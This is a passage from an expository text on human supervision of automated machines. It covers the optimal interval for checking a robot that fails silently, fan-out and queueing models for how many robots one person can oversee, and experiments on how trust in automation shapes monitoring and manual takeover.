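The four influences are also hard to separate in practice. In a 1950 study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, Fitts and colleagues treated the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked at some instruments more simply because their pointers moved faster. Nobody can settle this from the study, since Fitts and colleagues didn't record the readings. Eisma and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with SEEV, because fast pointers are also more noticeable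 and people may assume that they are more important. We therefore can't tell which machines a supervisor considers important just from a record of where the supervisor looked.

### The best interval for silent failures

The inspection robot introduced earlier is simpler than a cockpit. It is either working or stuck, and it gives no sign of which. Its supervisor can't respond to a moving pointer and learns nothing from one look about when the next failure will come, so there is no reason to make some intervals longer than others. The question is then how long the fixed interval should be. The answer depends on three quantities:

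- c, the cost of one look
- λ, the failure rate, or average number of failures per minute
- k, the cost of each minute that a failure goes unnoticed

Let T be the checking interval, the time from the start of one look to the start of the next. If each look costs c, looking once every T minutes costs c/T per minute.

Failures cost more the longer the interval is. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average and costs kT/2. With λ failures a minute, this comes to λkT/2 per minute. The total cost per minute is therefore

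C(T) = c/T + λkT/2

The first term falls as T gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, which means setting the derivative to zero:

−c/T² + λk/2 = 0

T = √(2c/λk)

For the robot, c = 1, λ = 1/800 and k = 4. So λk is 0.005, 2c/λk is 400, and the best interval is 20 minutes.

Looking once every 20 minutes takes up 5% of the supervisor's time, or 0.05 minutes per minute. Unnoticed failures account for another 0.05, for a total of 0.10. The two amounts are equal, as they always are at the best interval under this formula. Supervisors can therefore check their own practice by comparing the two. They are looking too often if looking takes much more time than they lose through late discovery, and too seldom if it takes much less.

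There are 40 intervals of 20 minutes in 800 minutes, so the supervisor will find a failure on about one look in 40. On the other 39 the robot is working properly, but those looks aren't mistakes, because the supervisor can't know in advance when the robot will have failed.

The formula also gives the largest chance the supervisor should accept of finding the robot stopped, which the neglect curve can't provide. At the best interval, this chance is 2.5%. If an unnoticed failure were more serious, the acceptable chance would be smaller, and the same robot would have a shorter neglect time.

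The derivation assumes that failures are rare compared with looks. A robot that is already stuck can't fail again, so the formula slightly overestimates the loss from unnoticed failures, by less than 1% for this robot. The supervisor doesn't need to keep exactly to 20 minutes, because the total hardly changes near its lowest point. Looking every 18 or 22 minutes would add less than 1%.

Factories have long faced a similar choice when they sample a production line to check whether it has drifted out of adjustment. *Economically Optimal Determination of the Parameters of X̄-Control Chart* minimises cost by choosing the time between samples, the size of each sample and how far a sample's average may stray before someone investigates. The supervisor in the running example chooses only the interval, because one look always shows whether the robot is working.

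### What the square root implies

Because of the square root, the best interval changes less than the failure rate does. If the robot fails a hundredth as often, once in 80,000 minutes instead of once in 800, the best interval grows only tenfold, to 200 minutes. Senders's rule makes the rate of looking proportional to bandwidth, so a signal that changes a hundred times more slowly needs a hundredth as many looks. His rule fixes how complete the observer's knowledge must be, regardless of the burden of looking, whereas the square-root rule balances that burden against the harm from failures.

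Improving the robot cuts the combined loss from looks and unnoticed failures to 0.01 per minute, a tenth of its earlier value. But a failure now goes unnoticed for 100 minutes on average instead of 10, so the average loss per failure rises from 40 minutes of the supervisor's time to 400. Some of the "automation paradox", in which failures become rarer but more severe as systems improve, would therefore occur even if supervisors did everything right. A long-undetected failure in a reliable machine does not by itself show that its supervisor was careless.

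Higher stakes shorten the interval again, and organisations often give a more reliable machine more important work. If the improved robot starts to monitor equipment where each minute of unnoticed failure does a hundred times as much harm, the best interval returns to 20 minutes. The extra reliability has made riskier work acceptable, but the supervisor spends as much time looking as before the improvement, and only one look in 4,000 finds anything.

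People may find it hard to wait as long as the formula recommends. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized both for each sample they took and for errors in their predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when the best strategy called for them. The students who watched Senders's slow dials also looked too often, although they had to remember the readings and may have been allowing for their own forgetfulness. Both results tentatively suggest that people check reliable machines too often, but the tasks were artificial and neither involved a machine that might break down.

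The formula also assumes that a look always reveals a failure. Suppose instead that each look has only a 50% chance of doing so. Half of the failures come to light at the first look, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third and so on. The average failure goes unnoticed for half an interval, as before, plus one whole extra interval, or 1.5T in all. The cost per minute becomes

C(T) = c/T + 1.5λkT

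and the best interval is √(c/1.5λk), or about 11.5 minutes for the original robot. The total cost rises from 0.10 to about 0.17.

When each check is less likely to reveal a failure, the supervisor needs to check more often, but this helps only if each check gives a new chance of finding the failure. Checking the central console of the *Royal Majesty* did not. If a robot's status light stays green when its camera has failed, the supervisor has to look at something else, such as the gauge readings.

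### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on harm building up steadily while a failure goes unnoticed, so that finding it sooner always reduces the harm. Some failures do all their damage at once, as when a machine opens the wrong valve or deletes the only copy of a file. If D is the cost of such a failure, the total cost per minute is c/T + λD. The interval T appears only in the first term, so the total is lowest if nobody ever checks. This result applies only to checks made after the action, which can't undo the damage. To prevent the damage, someone has to review the action before the machine takes it, which is the purpose of an approval gate for a software agent.

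Other harms grow faster the longer a failure goes unnoticed. If the harm grows with the square of that time, as it might with a spreading leak, the same method gives a cube root in place of the square root, so a hundredfold fall in the failure rate lengthens the best interval less than fivefold. Or the harm may come at a particular moment, as it did when the *Royal Majesty* ran aground. The supervisor then needs to look often enough to notice the problem in time to correct it, and an average harm per minute is of little use.

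The formula assumes that the robot is equally likely to fail in any minute, but it may fail more often after a software update, in a more cluttered part of the plant or as its parts wear out. The supervisor will be slow to discover this from experience. Even if nothing has changed, a robot that fails once in 800 minutes on average will fail at least twice in about 12% of eight-hour shifts. Two failures in one shift are therefore weak evidence that the robot has got worse, and a week without any is weak evidence that it has improved much. It is safer to shorten the interval when there is a reason to expect more failures, such as an update, and to lengthen it again as evidence accumulates.

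If a machine gives some warning before it fails, checking it at a fixed interval is wasteful. *Variable sampling interval control strategies for a process control problem* notes that control can be more efficient when the time to the next sample depends on the data. It considers an industrial process whose average drifts at random, and seeks limits for deciding when to adjust the process and when to sample it again. Elkind's equation follows the same logic. A supervisor who sees that a robot's battery is draining unusually fast should return sooner than one who sees nothing wrong. The 20-minute interval suits the inspection robot only because checking it gives no information about when it will next fail.

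The time lost to a look can also vary over the day. A supervisor who has just finished a report loses only the minute that the look takes, but one in the middle of a difficult calculation also loses the time needed to get back into it. If that raises the loss from one minute to four, the best interval doubles to 40 minutes. A supervisor whose work has natural breaks would do better to look at those breaks, even if they come a little early or late, than to set a timer for every 20 minutes.

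Once the supervisor has turned to a screen that shows several robots, checking a second one takes only a few more seconds, so it may be worth doing before it is due. But each robot that needs more than a glance keeps the supervisor from the others. The formula for a single machine leaves out this delay, and the total delay grows with the number of robots waiting.

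## Working out how many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor who looks at the inspection robot for one minute in every 20 has 19 minutes left, and could spend them on other robots. The simplest way to work out how many is to divide the supervisor's time by the time each robot takes. If a robot needs interaction time IT in each episode and can then run unattended for neglect time NT, its attention demand is

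AD = IT / (IT + NT)

Free time is the remaining share, 1 − AD. Fan-out is the inverse of attention demand:

FO = 1/AD = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 at the end stands for the robot the supervisor is attending to, and NT/IT is the number of other robots the supervisor can attend to during that robot's neglect time.

Excluding repairs, the inspection robot's attention demand is 5%, its free time is 95% and its fan-out is 20. If the robot fails once in 800 minutes and each failure takes the supervisor eight minutes to repair, repairs add one percentage point to attention demand. This raises attention demand to 6% and lowers fan-out to 16.7, so one person can supervise 16 robots instead of 20.

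The supervisor spends most of the 6% checking robots that are working properly. A robot that reliably reported its own failures would need only the 1% for repairs, so how the supervisor learns of failures can affect fan-out more than how often they occur.

### Olsen and Wood's races

Olsen and Wood used a slightly different equation, FO = AT/IT, where AT is activity time. It gives the same result as NT/IT + 1 if a robot keeps working while it has the supervisor's attention. If the robot stands still during that time, AT/IT is lower by one because it gives the average number of robots working at any moment rather than the total on the team.

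The direct way to measure fan-out is to keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. This takes many sessions, since each team size must be tested with several people on several tasks. Olsen and Wood instead gave each user 18 simulated robots, more than they thought anyone could manage, and measured how many were moving on average. They admitted that the surplus robots might add to the user's mental load.

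Olsen and Wood's early trials went badly. Some of the paid students made no serious effort. The robots all started in one corner of the maze and got in each other's way. When users could see the whole maze from the start, a few robots were enough. The two researchers call this task saturation, which means that a person can control more robots than are useful for the task. They then spread the robots around the edge, hid the unexplored parts of the maze, and turned the trials into races between eight people with cash prizes for the first three.

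In the first test, eight people ran eight races each to find ten targets in mazes where obstacles filled 35% of the space. A second test reduced the obstacles to 22%.

| Robot | Mean fan-out, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% | Mean fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
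| Plans a way round them | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

They tested the equation by comparing interaction effort across the three robots. They couldn't time interactions directly, so they rearranged the equation and calculated effort as AT/FO. All three robots had the same controls, so if the equation was right, the calculated effort should be the same for each, however much fan-out varied. Fan-out more than tripled from the simplest robot to the most capable, but the differences in effort were not statistically significant in either test.

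This supports the equation less than it seems to. Dividing the average time a robot runs after a command by the average number of robots running gives the average time between commands, whatever the user does in between. The results therefore show that people gave commands at about the same pace to all three kinds of robot. This is useful to know about the controls, but it doesn't show that users had reached the limit of their attention. With only eight people in each test, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that effort was constant. In the second test, effort ranged from 2.69 to 3.38, a gap of 26%.

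A gap of that size mattered in the third test, where Olsen and Wood lowered the screen's resolution so that users had to scroll around the maze. Effort rose, as expected with a worse display, by 25% for the bouncing robot and 26% for the planning robot. But it rose by 46% for the simplest robot, even though that robot had the same controls and should have shown the same increase. Its fan-out was only 1.12, so users were in effect driving one robot at a time, and they spent most of the interaction giving commands and very little of it planning.

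Speed also caused problems. At the highest speed tested with the simplest robot, fan-out was 0.89, so users couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time, and effort was about a fifth higher than at the lower speeds. With the bouncing robot, effort instead fell as speed rose, from 3.51 to 2.53, and fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62.

Olsen and Wood explain this by dividing an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. Choosing and remembering take longer when there are more robots. Interaction time therefore depends partly on fan-out, although the equation for calculating fan-out treats interaction time as fixed.

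### Small teams get more attention than they need

Neglect time also depends on team size, and the effect can be much larger. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying any robot still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

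Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, but larger teams collected no more than that. Teams of six or more also lost noticeably more robots. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six robots, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

They then asked whether someone who had watched a team of only one size could have predicted this. Such an observer could have estimated interaction time fairly well, since it differed by just over two seconds between the smallest and largest teams, but neglect time differed drastically. People with two robots had little to do, so they changed a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, and each change cut short a period of neglect. People with eight robots left each one alone until it reached its goal. People with larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, which made the journeys longer.

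The formula NT/IT + 1 therefore gave higher estimates when people already had more robots. It gave an estimate between four and six only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight. Counting the robots in motion, as Olsen and Wood did, had the same weakness and gave an estimate of about four for the eight-robot teams. A method based on how well each robot performed gave an estimate of three with data from most team sizes and five with data from the six-robot team.

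An organisation that measures neglect time with one robot per person will probably underestimate how many robots its staff could handle. Measuring it in an overloaded team can lead to an overestimate, because the recorded neglect time may include time when a robot needed help. People with eight robots left them alone for longer partly because they had no choice, and they were worse at choosing which robot to help next.

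### Waiting for attention

The simple formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each robot the moment its neglect time runs out. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tried to include the time robots spend waiting for the supervisor. Twelve people, most with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the supervisor had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened, which it did seven times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one.

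Cummings and Mitchell recorded three kinds of waiting:

| Why the drone waited | What they timed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| Queueing | Time a drone waited while the person dealt with another | 35.0 seconds |
| Lost situation awareness | Time a drone needed help while the person did nothing | 263.7 seconds |

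Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Supervisors' loss of situation awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. So even with only four drones to watch, their main problem was failing to notice that a drone needed them.

Interaction time already includes the waiting during an interaction, so the revised formula adds only the other two:

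FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Here WT is the waiting time caused by queues and by lost situation awareness. In the harder sessions, the revised formula gave a fan-out 36% to 67% lower than the original, depending on how the software helped the operator. The smallest reduction came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but in the harder sessions its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

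The size of these reductions is uncertain. Only three people used each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell caution that this limits how far the results apply elsewhere. They also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so someone thinking about a problem without touching the mouse could have counted as unaware.

The formula wrongly treats queueing as though it used up the supervisor's time. If a second robot waits while the supervisor repairs the first, the formula counts those minutes twice, as interaction time for the first robot and as waiting time for the second. Waiting caused by lost awareness is different, because the supervisor is not helping any robot during that time.

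Double counting would make the formula's predictions too low, and they were too low when Crandall and Cummings applied it to their maze experiment. They did find it more consistent than the other methods, since it gave similar answers whichever team size they measured. But Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as an upper limit, so its predictions shouldn't fall below the number of machines people can actually supervise.

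### Uneven demands and the order of service

A queue forms even when the average demand is within the supervisor's capacity. Suppose a robot runs for four minutes on average and then needs one minute of help, so that fan-out is five. If five such robots took turns perfectly, four would always be working while the supervisor helped the fifth. If both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution), standard queueing theory gives an average of only 3.2 working robots and an average wait of 1.2 minutes before help begins. The supervisor is still idle 20% of the time, because sometimes several robots need help at once and sometimes none does.

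More robots would fill those gaps. With eight, the supervisor is idle only 3% of the time, but each request waits more than three minutes. Going from five robots to eight raises the average number working by less than one, to 3.9.

This helps explain a disagreement about what fan-out means. Cummings and Mitchell call NT/IT + 1 an ideal upper bound. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as fan-out, so fan-out is a lower bound whenever interaction and neglect times vary. In the example above, a person can keep busy with more than five robots, but even with five, some robots will sometimes have to wait. Which bound matters depends on how harmful it is for a robot to wait.

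The order in which the supervisor helps robots also affects how long they wait. Suppose that one robot needs ten minutes of help and another needs five. If the supervisor starts with the longer job, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, a total of 25. Starting with the shorter job brings the total down to 20. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, extend this to a request that arrives when another job is already under way. They assume that an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning. With two robots, the supervisor should then switch only if

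new job + 2 × time already spent < current job

where both jobs are measured by their full length. Two minutes into a ten-minute job, it is worth switching to a job of five minutes, since 5 + 4 is less than 10, but not to one of seven.

Mau and Dolan simulated a team of 25 robots, each with a neglect time of 180 units, and counted how many a supervisor could finish helping within that time. They compared their rule with serving robots in order of arrival.

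| Average length of jobs | NT/IT | Served in order of arrival | Served by their rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about 15 | 12.0 | 10.88 | 11.55 |
| A mix of 5, 25 and 45 | 7.2 | 6.60 | 11.06 |
| A mix of 5, 45 and 85 | 4.0 | 3.65 | 8.40 |
| A mix of 5, 85 and 165 | 2.1 | 1.78 | 6.51 |

Doing the shortest jobs first lets the supervisor help far more robots in a given time when the jobs differ widely in length, but the order hardly matters when they are all about the same. Much of the gain comes from leaving long jobs until later, and Mau and Dolan acknowledge that these may wait a very long time. If every robot must eventually be helped, the total demand on the supervisor is the same in any order, because reordering the jobs doesn't shorten them.

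The rule also requires each robot to estimate how long its own problem will take to solve, and it treats all jobs as equally important. It would suit a team of inspection robots whose repairs varied in length, because a minute of lost readings matters equally whichever robot is stuck, but it would be dangerous if the longest job were also the most urgent.

Even a supervisor who knows in advance when each machine will need help can't always avoid conflicts. In *Attention and Communication*, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) imagined cars that drive themselves except at traffic circles, where one operator steers them by remote control. The operator can steer only one car at a time, so a planner must space the cars so that no two need steering at once. Nickerson and Skiena defined effective fan-out as the time the cars would take if they made the trip one after another, divided by the time they take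 when spaced as closely as is safe.

If circles make up 30% of the route, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 3.3. In Nickerson and Skiena's simulations, the best spacing achieved 2.8 when the cars took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one. Some attention was wasted because the gaps between circles didn't fit together neatly. Nickerson and Skiena still thought the formula was good enough for a first check of a plan's feasibility.

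Emergencies can't be spaced out like this. Nickerson and Skiena cite a study of off-road driving in which remote interventions lasted 161 seconds on average. If an operator had to deal with four cars in turn, each taking that long, the last would go unwatched for more than eight minutes.

### Robots that depend on one another

All these formulas treat robots as independent, so the supervisor can spend time away from one robot on any other. This assumption fails when robots work together. If two robots are pushing a box and one stops, the box turns or jams, so whoever steers them by hand has to attend to both. Each robot could run for a while by itself, but the supervisor can't use that time for anything else.

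Coordination demand is the share of a robot's neglect time that the supervisor must spend on the robots working with it. For the box-pushers under manual control it is 1, since no time is left over. It falls if the supervisor can give both robots a series of points to drive to and then leave them. A robot that needs one minute of attention and then runs for nine has a fan-out of ten under the simple formula. If its partners need three of those nine minutes, coordination demand is a third, leaving only six minutes for unrelated machines.

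Robots that depend on the same equipment can also fail together, causing delays that the average attention demand doesn't reflect. The inspection robots in the running example fail independently, and 16 of them would together need one repair every 50 minutes on average. But if a network fault stopped all 16 at once and each needed its own eight-minute repair, the last would wait two hours for the supervisor to start on it.

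Nickerson and Skiena suggest handling such peaks as call centres do. One person watches many vehicles and passes each problem to the next free operator, who gives it full attention while the first person keeps watching. They point out that a local emergency can swamp a local call centre, which is why some centres send the overflow to another time zone. A shared pool also reduces ordinary queueing, because a vehicle doesn't have to wait for one particular operator while another is idle.

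### The case for spare capacity

Sixteen inspection robots would take up 96% of the supervisor's time, leaving almost none for other work or for handling two robots that need repair at once. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the team to 11 robots.

Giving the operator spare time may also improve the machines' work. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated robots whose performance rises steadily while they have a person's attention and falls while they don't. A fully occupied operator returns to each robot only when its performance has reached the minimum, but an operator with spare time can keep performance higher by returning sooner or staying longer. In the simulation, total performance was highest when the operator used half the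 available capacity. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after a 20% penalty for the effort of communicating.

The figure of one half shouldn't be taken as a general rule, as Whetten and colleagues say. In their settings, a normal interaction raised a robot to only a tenth of its maximum performance, so extra attention from an operator with spare time could improve its performance many times over. Extra attention doesn't improve an inspection robot that already reads its gauges properly, although it helps the operator find failures sooner. The model also left out errors and the time people need to switch between robots.

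Whetten and colleagues also ran an experiment, with less striking results. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, using simulated robots to look for bombs or for both bombs and mines. When looking for both, each member of a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than someone working alone, answered 42% more of a simulated commander's questions, and reported less time pressure. But this spare capacity helped them find few extra mines, about 30 per pair compared with 28 for one person alone. The researchers think the easy mines had run out, since most lay near the entrances to buildings.

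Spare capacity is therefore worth keeping when demands come in bursts or when waiting does serious harm. In the queueing example, a supervisor with three robots instead of five would be busy 55% of the time, and the average wait would fall from 1.2 minutes to about half a minute.

### What a reported ratio counts

In February 2026, Waymo had about 43 robotaxis per remote assistant, a far higher ratio than any in these experiments. Olsen and Wood's best figure was 9.09 robots, and Crandall and Cummings found that teams did best with four to six. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, one person controlled up to 12 aircraft or eight ground vehicles.

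These numbers measure different things. Waymo's ratio divides all the cars in the fleet, including any that are parked, by all the assistants on duty, including any who are idle. Olsen and Wood counted only robots that were moving, and their users were racing for prize money. The figure of 16 inspection robots is a calculated limit for one person who has no other work and has to look for failures.

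The ratio alone therefore isn't enough to work out how much attention a car needs. If every car were on the road and every assistant fully occupied, attention demand would be 1/43, or 2.3%. If half the cars were parked, it would be 4.7% for those being driven. If the assistants were also busy only half the time, it would be 2.3% again. Outsiders can't tell which of these cases is true without knowing how often the assistants intervene.

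Even so, 43 cars per assistant is compatible with the fan-out formula. A simulated robot in the maze needed a new instruction every time it reached its goal or got stuck, while a robotaxi drives whole trips, so its neglect time should be much longer. The assistants also work as a large group. If any of them can answer any car, they can spend more of their time helping cars, without making the cars wait longer, than if each assistant had 43 cars of their own.

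The ratio depends just as much on who counts as a supervisor. Mau and Dolan reported that NASA's two Mars rovers, *Spirit* and *Opportunity*, needed a team of several hundred people in the mid-2000s, of whom dozens monitored and controlled the rovers around the clock. That is more than a hundred people per rover if the whole team is counted, or a few dozen for both rovers if only those at the controls are. Waymo's figure counts only its remote assistants and leaves out anyone who goes to a stranded car in person.

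Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the predictions would require knowing how many cars are driving at a given time, how often they need help, how long an assistant spends on each case and how long the car waits for help. The waiting time is especially important because a company can raise its ratio of cars to assistants simply by letting cars wait longer. A longer wait may delay a passenger by a few minutes if the car is stopped in a parking bay, but a car stopped on a railway crossing needs help immediately.

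## Recognising excessive supervision and what it costs

The limit of 16 inspection robots is for a supervisor who knows how often a robot fails. A supervisor who believes that failures are far more common than they are will manage fewer robots, even though the robots are just as good. Each minute without a check seems riskier, so the supervisor checks sooner. Most of the extra checks interrupt other work to look at a robot that is running well. Some supervisors also interrupt the robot by changing instructions that were working. All of this takes time from other robots and from the supervisor's own tasks.

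Suppose the supervisor thinks the robot fails once every 50 minutes, 16 times as often as it really does. The best checking frequency is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so the supervisor checks four times as often as necessary.

| | Accurate belief | Failures believed 16 times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Checking interval | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of time spent looking | 5% | 20% |
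| Loss from unnoticed failures, per minute | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Total cost per minute | 0.10 | 0.2125 |
| Looks for each failure found | 40 | 160 |
| Most robots one person can check, before repairs | 20 | 5 |

The extra looks cut the average time a failure goes unnoticed from 10 minutes to 2.5, which saves the equivalent of 30 minutes of the supervisor's work per failure. But the supervisor spends 120 extra minutes looking in order to save those 30.

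The supervisor could discover the mistake by logging the time spent looking and the loss from late discovery of failures. The two should be equal, but here the time spent looking is 16 times the loss, the same factor by which the supervisor overestimates the failure rate. However, with one failure every 800 minutes, it takes weeks to record enough failures for a reliable comparison.

The table leaves out any harm from interfering with the robot. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in earliest, and some made the robot perform worse. Similarly, Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, describe how a driver who distrusts an automated car keeps control even when the car could drive more safely and efficiently. Frequent checks may also become careless. In approval fatigue, for example, people stop reading a software agent's requests because there are so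 many.

### Trust and manual control in a milk plant

Much of the evidence on distrust and intervention comes from a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. A pump sends raw milk through a heater, and the operator tries to keep the milk between 70 and 85°C. The plant recirculates cooler milk and discards hotter milk. The operator can set the pump's flow rate by hand or leave it on automatic.

In two experiments with this plant, reported in *Trust in Automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to do the job by hand when they didn't. They monitored it more closely the less they trusted it.

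The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A supervisor might likewise start checking an inspection robot more often because it hesitates at doorways, even though it always gets through.

Distrust also spread from one function of a component to another, but operators' trust in an independent component of the same plant did not fall. If supervisors of robots behave the same way, they will needlessly check the navigation of a robot with a faulty gauge camera, but won't needlessly check the other robots in the building.

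Trust and monitoring are correlated, but either could cause the other. People who distrust a machine may watch it more, and watching it more also lets them see more of its flaws, which could lower their trust.

For *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. She excluded three from the analysis because they failed to control the level in the main vat. In some sessions the pump delivered 10% more milk than the operator had asked for, or a randomly varying amount, and in some the display had the same kinds of error. An erratic display alone lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, which fits Muir and Moray's finding about harmless flaws.

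Trust was again related to what operators did, but only modestly. It correlated at 0.31 with the time they left the pump on automatic and at −0.48 with the number of manual adjustments they made. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in automatic use and less than a quarter of the variation in manual adjustments. The experiment didn't measure monitoring, so it can't confirm that distrustful operators also monitor more.

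Even these correlations are less certain than they appear. They come from 324 runs by only nine people, six of whom never changed modes. Three always ran the pump by hand and three always left it on automatic. The automatic group gave higher trust ratings, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

John D. Lee, co-author of the 2004 review of trust in automation, worked with Moray on two earlier experiments using a plant of the same kind. In the first, published in 1992, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and partly recovered while the fault continued. Their 1994 experiment compared operators' trust in the automation with their confidence in running the plant themselves. Operators generally used the automation when their trust was greater and took over when their self-confidence was greater.

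A takeover is weak evidence of distrust, because an operator with an accurate view of a fairly good controller will still switch it off if he overrates his own skill. Telling him more about the controller won't correct his view of himself.

Leaving the automation on is equally ambiguous. The students in Jieun Lee's experiment kept the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in Muir and Moray's original experiment. In interviews, they indicated that they found manual control hard and expected better scores from the automatic pump. They may have relied on it mostly because they doubted themselves.

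A supervisor's self-confidence explains when they take over from a robot better than it explains how often they check it. A supervisor who does not know how to drive the robot by hand may still check it every five minutes.

### Searching a building with 24 robots

Taking over can be the right response when a machine performs poorly. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013) analysed an experiment in which pairs of people supervised 24 simulated robots searching a building for 34 victims. A path planner directed the robots, but the operators could take over any robot and steer it. Each pair completed three 25-minute trials.

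Operators spent significantly more time steering in later trials. Many complained afterwards that the planner sent robots back to places they had already explored and left others unsearched. Gao and colleagues concluded that operators had lost trust in the planner, but had no trust ratings to confirm this. The building's layout was also the same in all three trials, so operators may have steered more partly because they had learned where to send the robots.

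The researchers then grouped the 144 recorded trials by how often operators took over, and set aside seven that didn't fit the main groups. Operators found significantly fewer victims in the trials with the least steering than in the rest. In the trials with the most steering, they found no more victims than in those with a moderate amount, but reported more time pressure. Ratings of overall workload didn't differ significantly.

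If steering beyond the moderate level brought no benefit, it was excessive supervision. But the operators chose how much to steer, so the groups may also have differed in skill. Less able operators might have needed to steer constantly just to keep up.

Gao and colleagues also built a computer model of how trust and performance affect each other. The simulated operator judges the automation by dividing the current rate of finding victims by an expected rate, and trust moves towards that ratio after a delay. Lower trust leads to more steering, which helps find victims. Above a workload of 70%, each takeover becomes less useful.

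To reproduce the three groups, they changed only two settings, the operator's initial trust and the time constant that governs how slowly trust adjusts.

| Amount of steering | Initial trust | Time constant | Error in final number of victims | Variation in steering explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 30 minutes | 2.3% | 41% |
| Medium | 60% | 60 minutes | 1.7% | 81% |
| Low | 95% | 90 minutes | 0.4% | 20% |

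All three time constants are longer than a trial, so the simulated operator's trust is still adjusting to the evidence when the trial ends. If real trust changes this slowly, a supervisor who starts out distrusting a good machine could keep checking it too often long after seeing it perform well.

The close match with the number of victims doesn't show that the model is right, because the researchers chose the settings to fit the same data and built in the assumption that lower trust leads to more steering. They acknowledge that fitting one data set isn't enough to validate a model.

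The simulated operator also loses trust in a planner that is working as well as before, because the expected rate of finding victims stays constant while the actual rate falls as fewer victims remain. A plant supervisor could make the same mistake by judging a robot on how many leaks it reports after the repair crew has fixed most of them.

### Drivers with something else to do

Researchers can measure looking more directly with an eye tracker. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) used one on 30 drivers in a simulator for *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*. The car kept its lane and speed on a 70 mph highway but couldn't steer round stopped vehicles. While the car drove, the drivers earned a point each time they found a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen, and the highest scorers won cash. Drivers lost 15 points for getting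 within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for hitting one or triggering the emergency brake.

Each driver completed three sessions of about ten minutes. One had no spoken warnings. In another, a voice said "Stopped vehicle ahead" when the car approached a stopped vehicle. In the third, the voice added either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

| | No warning | Warning | Warning and advice |
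|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time watching the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time to take control after a stopped vehicle appeared | 9.1 seconds | 8.0 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

Drivers trusted the car more and watched the road less with either kind of warning than with none. Adding advice did not significantly change either measure. The type of warning also did not significantly affect heart rate, heart-rate variability or how often drivers switched their gaze between the road and the screen.

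The drop in road-watching fits the idea that trust frees attention, but the warnings also gave drivers a separate reason to look away. A driver who expects to be warned of an obstacle has less need to search for it, however much they trust the car's driving.

How long drivers waited before taking control is even harder to interpret. Petersen and colleagues treated a longer wait as a sign of trust, and drivers waited longer with advice than with a warning alone. But the instruction to take control came about nine seconds after the vehicle appeared, so drivers may simply have been waiting for it. Neither kind of warning changed the wait significantly compared with no warning.

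Petersen and colleagues' analysis only partly supports their claim that better awareness of the situation led to better performance on the letter task. When the analysis included trust and the type of warning as separate influences, neither significantly predicted how many searches a driver completed. When it allowed the effect of trust to vary with the type of warning, trust had a strong effect for drivers who received advice and little effect otherwise.

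One reason may be that there was little time to gain. Cutting road-watching from 18% to 12% of a ten-minute session frees only 36 seconds. A distrustful supervisor of inspection robots has much more time to recover, but might also need to know what the robots will do next to use it well.

### Can time left alone measure trust?

If people check a machine sooner when they distrust it, the time they leave it alone might show how much they trust it. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested a version of this idea with 60 people. The participants played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map about a metre wide, and they pressed a button if the robot entered certain squares. Half heard beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each person saw three runs of about a minute each, two of which contained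 an error.

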